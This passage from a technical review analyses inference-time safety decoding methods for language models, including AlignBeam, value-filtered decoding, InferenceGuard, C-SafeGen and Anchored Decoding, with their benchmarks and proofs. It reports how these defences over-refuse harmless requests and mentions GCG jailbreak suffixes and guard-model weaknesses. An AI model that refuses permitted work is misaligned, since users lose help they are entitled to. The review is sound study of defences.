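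With three starting tokens and the judge but no further mixed steps, refusals rose only from 17.5 to 30.4 percent on AdvBench and by less than 4 points on HarmBench. AdvBench refusals reached 92.7 percent with three mixed steps, 93.5 percent with six and 97.3 percent with twenty. Mixing more tokens also led to more refusals of harmless requests. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of such requests, refusals rose from 22.8 percent with six mixed tokens to 32.4 percent with twenty.

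Raising the safety model's weight, α, similarly stops helping beyond about 0.5. The refusal rate on AdvBench was 41.2 percent at α = 0.1, 81.0 at 0.25, 94.4 at 0.5 and 93.5 at 0.75. The formula predicts this if the safety model is nearly certain how to begin its response. Once it has half the weight, its first choice is selected almost regardless of what the main model prefers, so more weight changes little.

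Removing the judge made AlignBeam refuse slightly more harmful requests. Refusals rose from 94.4 to 97.9 percent on AdvBench and from 79.6 to 81.4 percent on HarmBench. Without a judge, the program returns the candidate that scores highest in the mixing and discards the other two, so generating one candidate should protect about as well as generating three. Chawla and colleagues estimate that a setting that uses less compute, with one candidate and three mixed tokens, keeps only about 80 percent of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

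Chawla and colleagues nevertheless credit candidate search with roughly half of the improvement. They tested this by replacing the safety model with its base version, which has had no chat or safety training. Refusals fell to 69.4 percent on AdvBench and 52.1 percent on HarmBench, still far above the unprotected model's rates. They attribute the remaining improvement to the search alone.

But the base version still supplied half the weight in every mixed step, and it can refuse too. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones. The safety prompt probably made refusals more likely. In another test, removing that prompt from the normal safety model lowered HarmBench refusals from 80.2 to 66.5 percent. The experiment with the base version therefore shows that the safety model's training adds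 about 25 points, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

### Time, harmless requests and answer quality

AlignBeam takes about twice as long per response with one candidate and about five times as long with three. Finishing the three candidates accounts for more than two thirds of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the per-token time ratios given earlier.

On the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on *XSTest* (2023) rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent. Chawla and colleagues count all of these as over-refusal, but they used all 450 XSTest prompts, of which 250 are harmless and 200 are harmful. A model that refused only the harmful prompts would refuse 44.4 percent of them all. The 40.0 percent figure is also unstable, since another run with the same listed settings gave 24.4 percent.

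The results are clearer on two sets that contain only harmless requests, where refusals rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent on the hard part of OR-Bench and from 10 to 26 percent on JBB-Benign. *OR-Bench* (2024) made the first set difficult by building it from safe prompts that several leading models rejected. Chawla and colleagues report a much larger rise, from 12.3 to 56.8 percent, on OR-Bench's "toxic" part, which they describe as harmless. But *OR-Bench* put prompts in that part because a moderator had judged them unsafe, so many of those refusals were probably correct.

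Smaller safety models over-refuse more. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, the system refused 41.1 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts with a 7-billion-parameter safety model and 62.8 percent with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller safety model also stopped fewer HarmBench requests.

AlignBeam's effect on answer quality remains largely unknown. The maths model's GSM8K score fell only from 77.0 to 76.6 percent, but Chawla and colleagues ran this test with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the safety model. The safety tests used three candidates and the safety prompt, and nobody has measured GSM8K with those settings. An operator can't switch between the two settings without knowing in advance which requests are harmful.

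The medical test is even weaker evidence. MedLlama's accuracy on MedQA, which the paper describes as a multiple-choice exam, fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25 percent. MedLlama started below chance, so it had almost no measurable medical knowledge to lose, and the small drop can't show that AlignBeam preserved that knowledge.

Because AlignBeam mixes only a short opening, the main model decides when to stop, except in very short answers. This is one clear advantage over mixing throughout. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), general chat models guided a maths specialist over the whole response. With Qwen3-8B as the guide, GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.0 to 27.7 percent. In 84.8 percent of the wrong responses, the correct answer was somewhere in the text, but the guide had kept the specialist writing after it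 should have stopped. Three other guides lowered accuracy by only 2.5 to 3.2 points, and nothing measured beforehand predicted which guide would cause trouble.

### Cheaper alternatives

Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with simpler defences on the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. One of these defences used the fixed opening "I cannot comply with that request because", which the main model then had to continue. All figures are refusal rates in percent, measured by phrase matching.

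| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench, hard | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 99.4 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 61.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

On harmful requests, the fixed opening did as well as AlignBeam or slightly better. The judge rated 91.6 percent of HarmBench responses harmless under each defence. This fits the finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that a model without safety training usually continues a refusal once it has begun. The fixed opening also doesn't require a second model.

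The apparent tie on harmless requests is misleading, though, because every response under the fixed opening begins with a refusal, even if the user only asked for a recipe. The refusal count presumably covered only the text after the opening, since "I cannot" is on the list of refusal phrases and including it would have made the rate 100 percent. AlignBeam's opening depends on the request, which is the best argument for mixing distributions rather than using a fixed opening.

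Llama Guard stopped more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also blocked more harmless ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the users. Li, Sun and colleagues found that a small version of Llama Guard blocked 98.6 percent of their dangerous medical questions but only 7.4 percent of ordinary clinical exam questions, far below the 34.5 percent for deliberately difficult OR-Bench prompts. Its main weakness in their test was that blocked users got no useful advice. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness without the filter and 1.3 with it.

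Chawla and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3.9 to 6 times for Llama Guard, about the same as for AlignBeam with three candidates. But they ran the filter in the same three-candidate program. A filter that checks each prompt once would normally add much less delay.

An operator with access to the original chat model can also repair the specialist directly. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, finds the direction in the original model's internal state that triggers refusals, then edits the specialist's weights to strengthen that direction on harmful requests. This requires no further training and adds no computation during generation. On the finance version of Gemma 2, compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 71.8 to 7.0 percent. Across five specialists, refusals of ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 points, although those instructions weren't chosen to sound dangerous.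 The repair was much less complete on Llama 2, where the gibberish attack GCG still succeeded 43 percent of the time against the law version and 47 percent against the finance version.

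## Value-filtered decoding: a classifier that vetoes tokens

The methods described so far get their safety signal from a language model's probabilities, which also reflect that model's style, typical response length and mistakes. A classifier that predicts only whether a response will be safe avoids much of this. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a classifier to remove tokens that would probably lead to an unsafe response. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities from the main model.

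### GeDi and FUDGE

An ordinary text classifier is slow to use during decoding because it has to read every possible continuation separately. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a small language model trained to write either toxic or non-toxic text, depending on a marker at the start. The model produces one next-token distribution for each marker, and Bayes' rule combines the two to give the probability that the text would be non-toxic after each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is equally likely to be toxic or not, and the small model gives a token a probability of 0.001 in non-toxic text and 0.009 in toxic text. The probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with that token is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.009), or 10 percent.

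GeDi raises this chance to a power greater than one, multiplies it by the main model's probability for the token, and removes tokens that are unlikely to be non-toxic. With GPT-2 XL as the main model, adding a guide about a quarter of its size increased the time per token by a factor of about 1.6, from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, the slow method in the DExperts comparison, took 3.1 seconds per token. Human raters scored toxicity from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how the guide was trained. The raters saw no loss of quality, although GeDi produced much less fluent text in the later test by Liu and colleagues.

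*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) went back to an ordinary classifier and trained it to look ahead by giving every opening fragment of a training text the label of the finished text. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete couplets with a ten-syllable line. Seven syllables into a line that had to rhyme with "fear", the system could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. FUDGE completed 44 percent of the couplets correctly, compared with 21 percent for a version of GPT-2 tuned on similar text and none for GPT-2 alone.

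FUDGE saves time by scoring only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. Yang and Klein note that FUDGE can't guarantee the desired attribute, partly because of this shortcut and partly because the classifier's predictions are approximate. They tested it on poetry, topic control and formal translation, not on harmful requests.

### The value function and the exponential rule

Later methods define the value v more precisely, as the probability that a response will end up safe if the main model writes the rest on its own. Value therefore depends on the main model as well as the text so far. The same risky half-sentence has a higher value for a model that often corrects itself than for one that doesn't.

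The exponential rule comes from looking for a next-token distribution q that has a high average value but stays close to the main model's distribution p. The quantity to maximise is

Σ q(x)·v(x) − (1/λ)·KL(q‖p),

where v(x) is the value after adding token x. A larger λ puts less weight on staying close to p. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

−(1/λ) · Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / (p(x)·exp(λ·v(x))) ).

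Now let Z be the sum of p(x)·exp(λ·v(x)) over the vocabulary, and let

q\*(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·v(x)) / Z.

The quantity then equals (log Z − KL(q‖q\*)) / λ. Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the best choice.

Controlled Decoding (2023) samples from this distribution. ARGS (2024) adds instead of multiplying. From the main model's most likely tokens, it picks the one with the highest p(x) + w·v(x), where w is the weight of the value. CARDS draws a token from the main model and accepts it with probability min(1, exp((v(x) − τ)/β)), drawing again after a rejection. It always accepts tokens whose value is at least τ, and the probability falls exponentially below that. The threshold τ rises as the response gets longer. Einbinder and colleagues gave all three methods the same learned value, so their experiments compare only the decoding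 rules.

### Removing tokens below a threshold

Value-filtered decoding replaces the exponential with a hard cut. It removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and renormalises:

p_c(x) = p(x) / Z if v(x) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the main model's of all distributions that exclude those tokens. In the following example, A probably leads to an unsafe response, while B and C are fairly safe.

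| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Value | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability times value, as in FUDGE | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Exponential rule, λ = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Exponential rule, λ = 2 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Exponential rule, λ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| CARDS, τ = 0.8, β = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Value filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

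At λ = 2, the exponential rule still picks A more than a quarter of the time. A λ high enough to push A below 1 percent also makes C more likely than B, although the main model gives B three times the probability of C. ARGS with w = 1.5 picks C. The filter removes A and leaves the three-to-one ratio between B and C unchanged. Its drawback is the sharp cutoff, which removes a token with a value of 0.49 but leaves one with 0.51 unaffected.

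The classifier is a small three-layer network that reads the main model's internal state. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had labelled every response safe or unsafe. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Draw one token from the main model's distribution and estimate the value of the response with that token added.
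2. Keep the token if the estimate is at least c.
3. Otherwise draw 39 more candidates and keep the first one that passes.
4. If none passes, keep the candidate with the highest estimate.

Redrawing until a token passes is equivalent to sampling from the renormalised distribution, so the program doesn't have to compute values for the whole vocabulary. Unlike SafeDecoding, the filter stays active throughout the response.

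### What the theorems guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues prove two main results about a filter that uses the exact values. The first is that filtering never makes the main model less safe on any prompt. The current value is the average of the next tokens' values, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, it is 0.6·0.1 + 0.3·0.7 + 0.1·0.9 = 0.36. Removing tokens with values below a threshold never lowers this average, and here it raises it to 0.75.

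Exact values would allow a much stronger result. Once the last token is in place, nothing is left to predict, so the value is either 0 or 1. The filter would reject any last token that completed an unsafe response, so every finished response would be safe. It also couldn't get stuck after an acceptable first token. The current value is an average of the possible next tokens' values, so if it is at least c, at least one of those tokens must have a value of at least c. Any threshold above zero would work, so there would be hardly any conflict between safety and leaving harmless responses alone. The exponential rule doesn't guarantee safe responses even with exact values, because a last token that makes the response unsafe keeps a weight of exp(0) = 1, compared with only 7.4 for a safe last token at λ = 2.

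The other result limits needless interventions, meaning cases where the filter rejects a token in a response that would have turned out safe. If p is the share of the main model's responses to a prompt that are safe, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

For several prompts, the bound uses the average of (1 − p)/p over the safe responses. If c is 0.2 and every prompt has a 90 percent chance of a safe response, the bound is 0.25 · 0.111, or about 2.8 percent.

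A simple count explains this. Of 1,000 responses, 900 end up safe and 100 unsafe. When a response's value first drops below 0.2, it joins a group in which fewer than one in five will end up safe, or less than one safe response for every four unsafe ones. This group has at most 100 unsafe responses, so it has fewer than 25 safe ones, which is less than 2.8 percent of the 900.

Einbinder and colleagues prove the bound with a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. They divide the current odds that the response will be unsafe, (1 − v)/v, by the odds at the start. Among responses that end up safe, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. Under Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches L is at most 1/L. In the example, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36, so the probability is at most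 1/36, which is again 2.8 percent.

### Learned values and calibration

Neither theorem holds for estimated values, and nobody knows the exact ones. The classifier in these experiments ranked responses well, but its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.2 therefore doesn't correspond to a 20 percent chance of safety.

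Conformal calibration can restore the bound on needless interventions by setting the threshold from held-out examples. Einbinder and colleagues took the safe responses among 1,000 held-out ones and recorded the lowest estimated value each one reached. They then chose the highest threshold that would have disturbed at most a permitted number of them. With n safe responses and a target rate α, that number is (n + 1)·α rounded down, minus one. On one dataset, about 860 of the held-out responses were safe, so a target of 5 percent would allow 42 disturbed responses.

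The expected rate of needless interventions is then at most α if future prompts come from the same source as the held-out ones. This bound holds no matter how bad the classifier is. The measured rates closely followed α.

Calibration doesn't restore the theorem's safety guarantee, though. A classifier that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way and would keep needless interventions below α, but it wouldn't improve safety.

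### Experiments

Einbinder and colleagues used small open models from Mistral, Meta and Google, with prompts from three public collections that contain many harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model rated harmless.

| Dataset | Main model alone | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Filter's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 0.45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 0.85 |
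| BeaverTails | 86 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 0.65 |

The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so only the difference between the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly more than chance. That comparison is also the least fair. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings tried, which barely changes the probabilities in the example above. The filter ran at α = 0.85, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against because it permits changes to 85 percent of safe responses. They chose these two settings because they put similar demands on the average value, not because each was its method's best.

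Over the full range of settings, the filter's clearest advantage was that its responses stayed closer to the main model's. At the same level of safety, it was about as helpful as the other methods or slightly more helpful on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The results for different values of α show how much the filter has to change to improve safety. These are the figures for HH-RLHF:

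| α | Harmless | Helpful | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At α = 0.05, where the guarantee against needless interventions is strong, the filter was no safer than the main model alone. Cutting harmful responses from 16 to 6.5 percent required α = 0.45, which lets the filter interfere with almost half of safe responses. The drop in helpfulness is less worrying than it looks, because the judge rated a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when that was to help with a crime.

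Generation takes about 54 percent longer per token at α = 0.85 than at 0.05. The classifier needs the main model's internal state after each candidate token, which the main model has to compute anyway for tokens it keeps, so the extra time probably comes mostly from rejected tokens. The other methods ran at similar speeds.

A filtered response can also be worse than the original. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the main model declined and suggested legal alternatives. The filter, at α = 0.25, replaced a word in the refusal, and the response went on to describe what the weapon contains. The filter improved the response in another example, where the main model began a guide to opening fire hydrants and the filtered version told the user not to open them without authorisation.

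### Errors in the value estimates

In theory, the filter should tolerate errors in the values well if few tokens have values near the threshold. In the three-token example, errors of up to 0.15 would change nothing, because no value is that close to 0.5. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, under the exponential rule, errors of that size can move up to tanh(0.15·λ/2) of the total probability between tokens, which is 15 percent at λ = 2 and 64 percent at λ = 10. But if many values lie close to the threshold, the filter can do worse than the exponential rule.

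To test this, they added random noise to the estimates, up to twice as large as the estimates' normal variation within a response. The filter had the higher harmlessness score in 14 of 15 comparisons. But it also started higher, and the noise lowered its score at least as much as Controlled Decoding's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest amount of noise lowered the filter's score from 93.5 to 87.5 percent, while Controlled Decoding stayed at 79.5. At λ = 0.2, the exponential rule uses the value so little that errors hardly affect it. A useful test would compare the methods at settings where both make the main model much safer.

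The judge is another reason for caution, because the same Llama model labelled the classifier's training data, selected the safe responses for calibration and rated the final results. If it consistently misjudges some kind of response, the classifier learns the same mistake and the final score doesn't reflect it. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 91.4 percent, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. The prompts were ordinary requests, not jailbreaks, and nobody in these experiments searched for harmful text that the classifier would rate as safe.

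### InferenceGuard: staying within a budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer a much stronger guarantee. A cost model gives each token a safety cost, and the running total must stay within a budget, set at 10 in the experiments, "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This constraint applies to every response, whereas an ordinary one would limit only the average total over many responses.

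The proof includes the remaining budget in the state the model uses to pick its next token, and it assigns an infinite penalty to any response that uses up the budget. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite penalty makes the expected penalty infinite. So if an optimal policy (a rule for choosing tokens) has a finite expected penalty, it stays within budget with probability one.

This argument assumes that such a policy exists for the prompt and that the program finds it exactly. It also assumes that no token has a negative cost, although most of the average costs in the experiments are negative. And it concerns only the cost model's scores, so a harmful response that the cost model misses counts as safe.

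The actual program, InferenceGuard, is an approximate search. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A critic with 0.7 billion parameters predicts whether each continuation will stay within budget and how good the finished answer will be. If the program finds no safe continuation, it tries again with different tokens.

InferenceGuard raised the share of responses within budget from 29.5 to 91.0 percent on Alpaca-7B, which has little safety training, and from 75.9 to 100 percent on Beaver-7B, which has more. About 9 percent of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget, although in theory they would almost surely stay within it. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results.

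A response that gets a low score from the cost model can also be a poor answer. When ARGS used only the cost model to steer Beaver, 98.4 percent of responses stayed within budget, but the average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01 and the printed examples are barely grammatical. InferenceGuard avoided this, and its helpfulness scores were higher than the main models'.

The method is very slow, however. An average response took 71 seconds instead of 1.1 on Alpaca and 39 seconds instead of 1.2 on Beaver. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

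### C-SafeGen: certifying an average risk

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a response one claim (roughly a sentence) at a time. After each claim, a guard model such as Llama Guard rates the text so far. If the guard model flags it, the program deletes the latest claim and the main model writes it again. If the program makes too little progress, it randomly perturbs the main model's stored internal state to get more varied attempts. A response took less than 5 seconds on average, compared with more than 40 for generating ten responses and picking the safest.

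The certificate comes from a separate statistical step. The risk of a response is one minus the guard model's probability that it is safe. Kang and colleagues measure the average risk on a set of calibration prompts and compute an upper limit on the true average that holds with a chosen confidence. For example, if the average is 5 percent over 500 prompts, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 8 percent. The proof covers only the average, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on the risk of each response. An operator can also test several settings this way and keep those whose certified risk is low enough.

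This procedure works for any way of generating text, including an unprotected model, for which it would certify a higher risk. It shows how safe a system is on a certain kind of prompt, as judged by the guard model, but doesn't make the system safer. Anchored Decoding, by contrast, has a guarantee relative to a trusted language model and needs no classifier.

Deleting and rewriting claims doesn't necessarily produce exactly the main model's distribution restricted to acceptable responses, although Kang and colleagues also state that it does. They assume that one unsafe claim makes the whole response unsafe and that at least one acceptable response exists, but these assumptions aren't enough. Suppose half of all responses open with claim A and half with claim B, both acceptable. Everything that follows A is acceptable, but only a tenth of what follows B is, so 10 out of 11 acceptable responses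 open with A. The program opens with A only half the time, because when the claim after B is unacceptable, it rewrites that claim and keeps B. A value function would give B a lower score from the start, whereas the guard model rates only what is already written.

In tests on two Llama models, claim-by-claim rewriting had the lowest risk of six approaches, including SafeDecoding, and the measured risks stayed below their certified limits. The prompts included gibberish suffixes that Kang and colleagues had optimised with the GCG attack against the main model but not the guard model. They acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the guard model and may fail if users' prompts change. The certified limit would therefore no longer apply if a new type of jailbreak appeared.

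## Anchored Decoding: a limit on how far output may move from a trusted model

Anchored Decoding limits how far the main model's output can move from the output of a second language model, which the operator trusts. A proof shows that the limit holds for the whole response. Unlike value-filtered decoding and C-SafeGen, the method needs no classifier.

The method comes from copyright research. A large main model may reproduce memorised passages of novels word for word. The safety model is much less likely to do so, because its developers trained it only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

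### Near access-freeness

A copyright holder in the United States who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, it needs a safe model that never saw C in training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

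D(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k.

D measures the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. It can be the KL divergence, which is an average of log(p(y)/safe_C(y)), or the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which is the maximum of that logarithm over all responses y. If the maximum is at most k bits, no event can be more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model. With a limit of 10 bits, a page that the safe model would reproduce with probability 10⁻⁶⁰ has probability at most about 10⁻⁵⁷ under p.

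The limit generally does not prevent p from reproducing text that the user supplies. If the prompt contains a page of a novel and an instruction to print it, the safe model will probably print it, so p can do the same without breaking the limit.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half, with each protected work in only one half, and train one model on each. At least one of the two models has therefore never seen a given work, so a combination that stays close to both satisfies the condition. Their algorithm CP-Δ uses the pointwise minimum of the two distributions when D is the maximum divergence, and their equal geometric mixture when D is the KL divergence.

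For the minimum, p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y))/Z. This makes p(y) at most 1/Z times both q₁(y) and q₂(y), so k is at most log(1/Z). Suppose each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the other. The minimum removes both memorised texts, so Z is 0.5 and k is 1 bit.

CP-Δ, a special case of consensus sampling, is hard to run on a large language model because it combines the probabilities of whole responses. Vyas and colleagues therefore also propose CP-k, which draws a finished response from any model, such as one trained on all the data. CP-k accepts the response only if the response's probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model, and otherwise draws again. If CP-k accepts a share ν of the draws, the limit is k + log(1/ν), so the guarantee weakens as it rejects more often.

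CP-Fuse, a later method, combines two such models token by token. It chooses the next-token distribution that minimises the larger of two totals, one for each model. Each total adds the KL divergence of the candidate distribution from that model's to the logarithm of how much more likely the text so far is under the combination than under that model. If the text has begun to follow a passage that only the first model memorised, the second model's total is high, so CP-Fuse moves towards the second model. CP-Fuse has no strength setting. It also assumes two equally capable models whose training data share no protected works, and few existing models come in such pairs.

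### The rule for one token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use an unequal pair instead: any capable main model and a single, usually much smaller, safety model. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution p that is closest to the main model's distribution r while staying within a limit k of the safety model's distribution s:

minimise KL(p‖r), subject to KL(p‖s) ≤ k.

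The standard way to solve this is to put a price λ on divergence from the safety model and minimise KL(p‖r) + λ·KL(p‖s). The probabilities must also add up to one, which contributes a constant c. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

log(p(x)/r(x)) + 1 + λ·(log(p(x)/s(x)) + 1) + c = 0.

Collecting the terms in log p(x) and exponentiating gives

p(x) = r(x)^(1/(1+λ)) · s(x)^(λ/(1+λ)) / Z.

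The output distribution p is a geometric mixture of the main model's distribution and the safety model's distribution s. A larger penalty on divergence from s gives the safety model more weight. The program searches for the weight at which KL(p‖s) equals the limit k. If the main model's distribution is already within the limit, it stays unchanged. If k is zero, the next token comes from the safety model alone.

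In the following example, the main model has memorised a sentence and gives the next word a probability of 90 percent, while the safety model gives that word a low probability. The limits are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Limit k | Main model's weight | Memorised word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (safety model alone) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
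| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3.9 (main model unchanged) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Anchored Decoding limits how far the output may diverge from the trusted model and adjusts the strength at every token to stay within that limit, so it doesn't change the main model's distribution where the two models roughly agree. Most rules in the earlier sections instead fix the strength in advance, which lets the divergence vary.

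### A budget for the whole response

The limits for single tokens add up because the probability of a response is a product. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so for a response y

log(p(y)/s(y)) = Σ log(p(yₜ)/s(yₜ)),

where each term on the right uses the probabilities of token t given the text before it. Averaging both sides over the responses that the combination produces turns the left side into the KL divergence for whole responses. The right side becomes the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. If every step stays within its limit whatever the text so far, the whole response stays within the sum of the limits. With 1.5 nats per token and at most 200 tokens, the total budget K is 300 nats.

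The best choice at each token doesn't necessarily give the best distribution over whole responses, as He and colleagues acknowledge. This may reduce quality somewhat, but the guarantee still holds.

A fixed limit at every token would waste much of the budget, because the two models agree on many words. Anchored Decoding saves what it doesn't use. Counting tokens from zero, the limit at token t is

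kₜ = max(0, (t + 1)·k − amount used so far − deduction).

Suppose k is 1.5, there is no deduction, and the first ten tokens use 0.2 nats each. The eleventh token can then use up to 11·1.5 − 2 = 14.5 nats, which is enough for a memorised word or for a rare name that the safety model would hardly ever write.

The deduction depends on the prompt. For each prompt token, the program computes the logarithm of the ratio of the main model's probability to the safety model's. It then averages the five largest values, counting negative ones as zero. A high average suggests that the main model has memorised the prompt, which might be the first lines of a famous novel. If the deduction is 6 nats and k is 1.5, the limit is zero for the first four tokens, so the safety model alone generates them.

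He and colleagues introduced the deduction because copying tended to start early in a response. They also tested whether divergence is a good sign of memorisation, using 180 prompts each from protected novels, biography requests and recent stories on Reddit. The stories were newer than the main model's training data, so it couldn't have memorised them. When the main model wrote alone, very large divergences from the safety model were most common after prompts from the novels. The stories are also fiction, so style is less likely to explain the difference.

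Both additions helped in tests with Llama 3.1 70B. Removing the deduction worsened the trade-off between copying and quality, as did averaging over the whole prompt instead of the five largest values. A fixed limit with no saving also did worse, as did letting the main model write freely until it used up the budget and then switching to the safety model.

### What the limit guarantees

A KL limit restricts unlikely events less than one might expect. Let p now be the safety model's probability of some event, such as reproducing a particular page, and q its probability under the combination. Grouping all responses into those with the event and those without it can't increase the divergence, so

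q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The parts q·ln q and (1 − q)·ln(1 − q) add up to at least −ln 2, and the part containing ln(1 − p) only makes the left side larger. Therefore

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The bound falls only slowly as p shrinks because it depends on the logarithm of p. This happens because KL divergence is an average. Suppose a system reproduces a page once in every 100 responses and otherwise behaves like the safety model, which would reproduce the page with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. The system's KL divergence from the safety model is only about 1.3 nats.

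He and colleagues also derive a worst-case version, which limits the largest logarithm instead of the average. Its rule caps each token separately:

p(x) = min(c·r(x), e^k·s(x)),

where the program chooses c so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example above, with k = 1.5, this reduces the memorised word to 0.045, compared with 0.47 under the KL rule. The limits again add up over the response, and no event can be more than e^K times as likely as under the safety model.

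The table compares the two guarantees for an event to which the safety model gives a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰.

| Total budget K | Highest probability, KL version | Highest probability, worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| 100 nats | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 300 nats | no limit | no limit |

Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for KL divergence that is almost as strong as the worst-case bound, but only if the logarithm of the probability ratio is rarely far from its average.

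He and colleagues treat 1.5 nats per token, or 300 nats in total, as a representative setting. With that budget, neither version guarantees anything about an event to which the safety model gives a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Longer passages are better protected. If the safety model gives each of a passage's 200 tokens a probability of 5 percent, the passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰. The KL version then allows the passage to be copied up to half the time, while the worst-case version limits the probability of copying to about 10⁻¹³⁰.

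In tests by He and colleagues, the worst-case version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. They kept the KL version as the main one, arguing that a worst-case limit is too strict for copyright because courts look at the overall similarity of two works.

### Combining models byte by byte

Like most of the other rules, this one needs the models to share a vocabulary, but Comma 7B, one of the best openly licensed models, has its own. To get around this, He and colleagues trained a smaller model, TinyComma 1.8B, with Llama 3.1's vocabulary. They also wrote a version of Anchored Decoding that works with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, and a byte has only 256 possible values.

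An existing tool, ByteSampler, converts each model's next-token distribution into a next-byte distribution. Suppose a model's possible next tokens are "the", "then" and "a", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The next byte is "t" with probability 0.7 and "a" with probability 0.3. After "t", the tool keeps only the tokens that fit the text so far and repeats the calculation. Because it accounts for every way of splitting the text into tokens, it preserves the model's distribution over texts exactly, which AlignBeam's translation does not.

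The only other change is that the limit now applies to each byte. An English token is about four bytes long, so He and colleagues allow 800 bytes where they would allow 200 tokens. The same k therefore gives four times the total budget and a weaker guarantee.

### Experiments on copying

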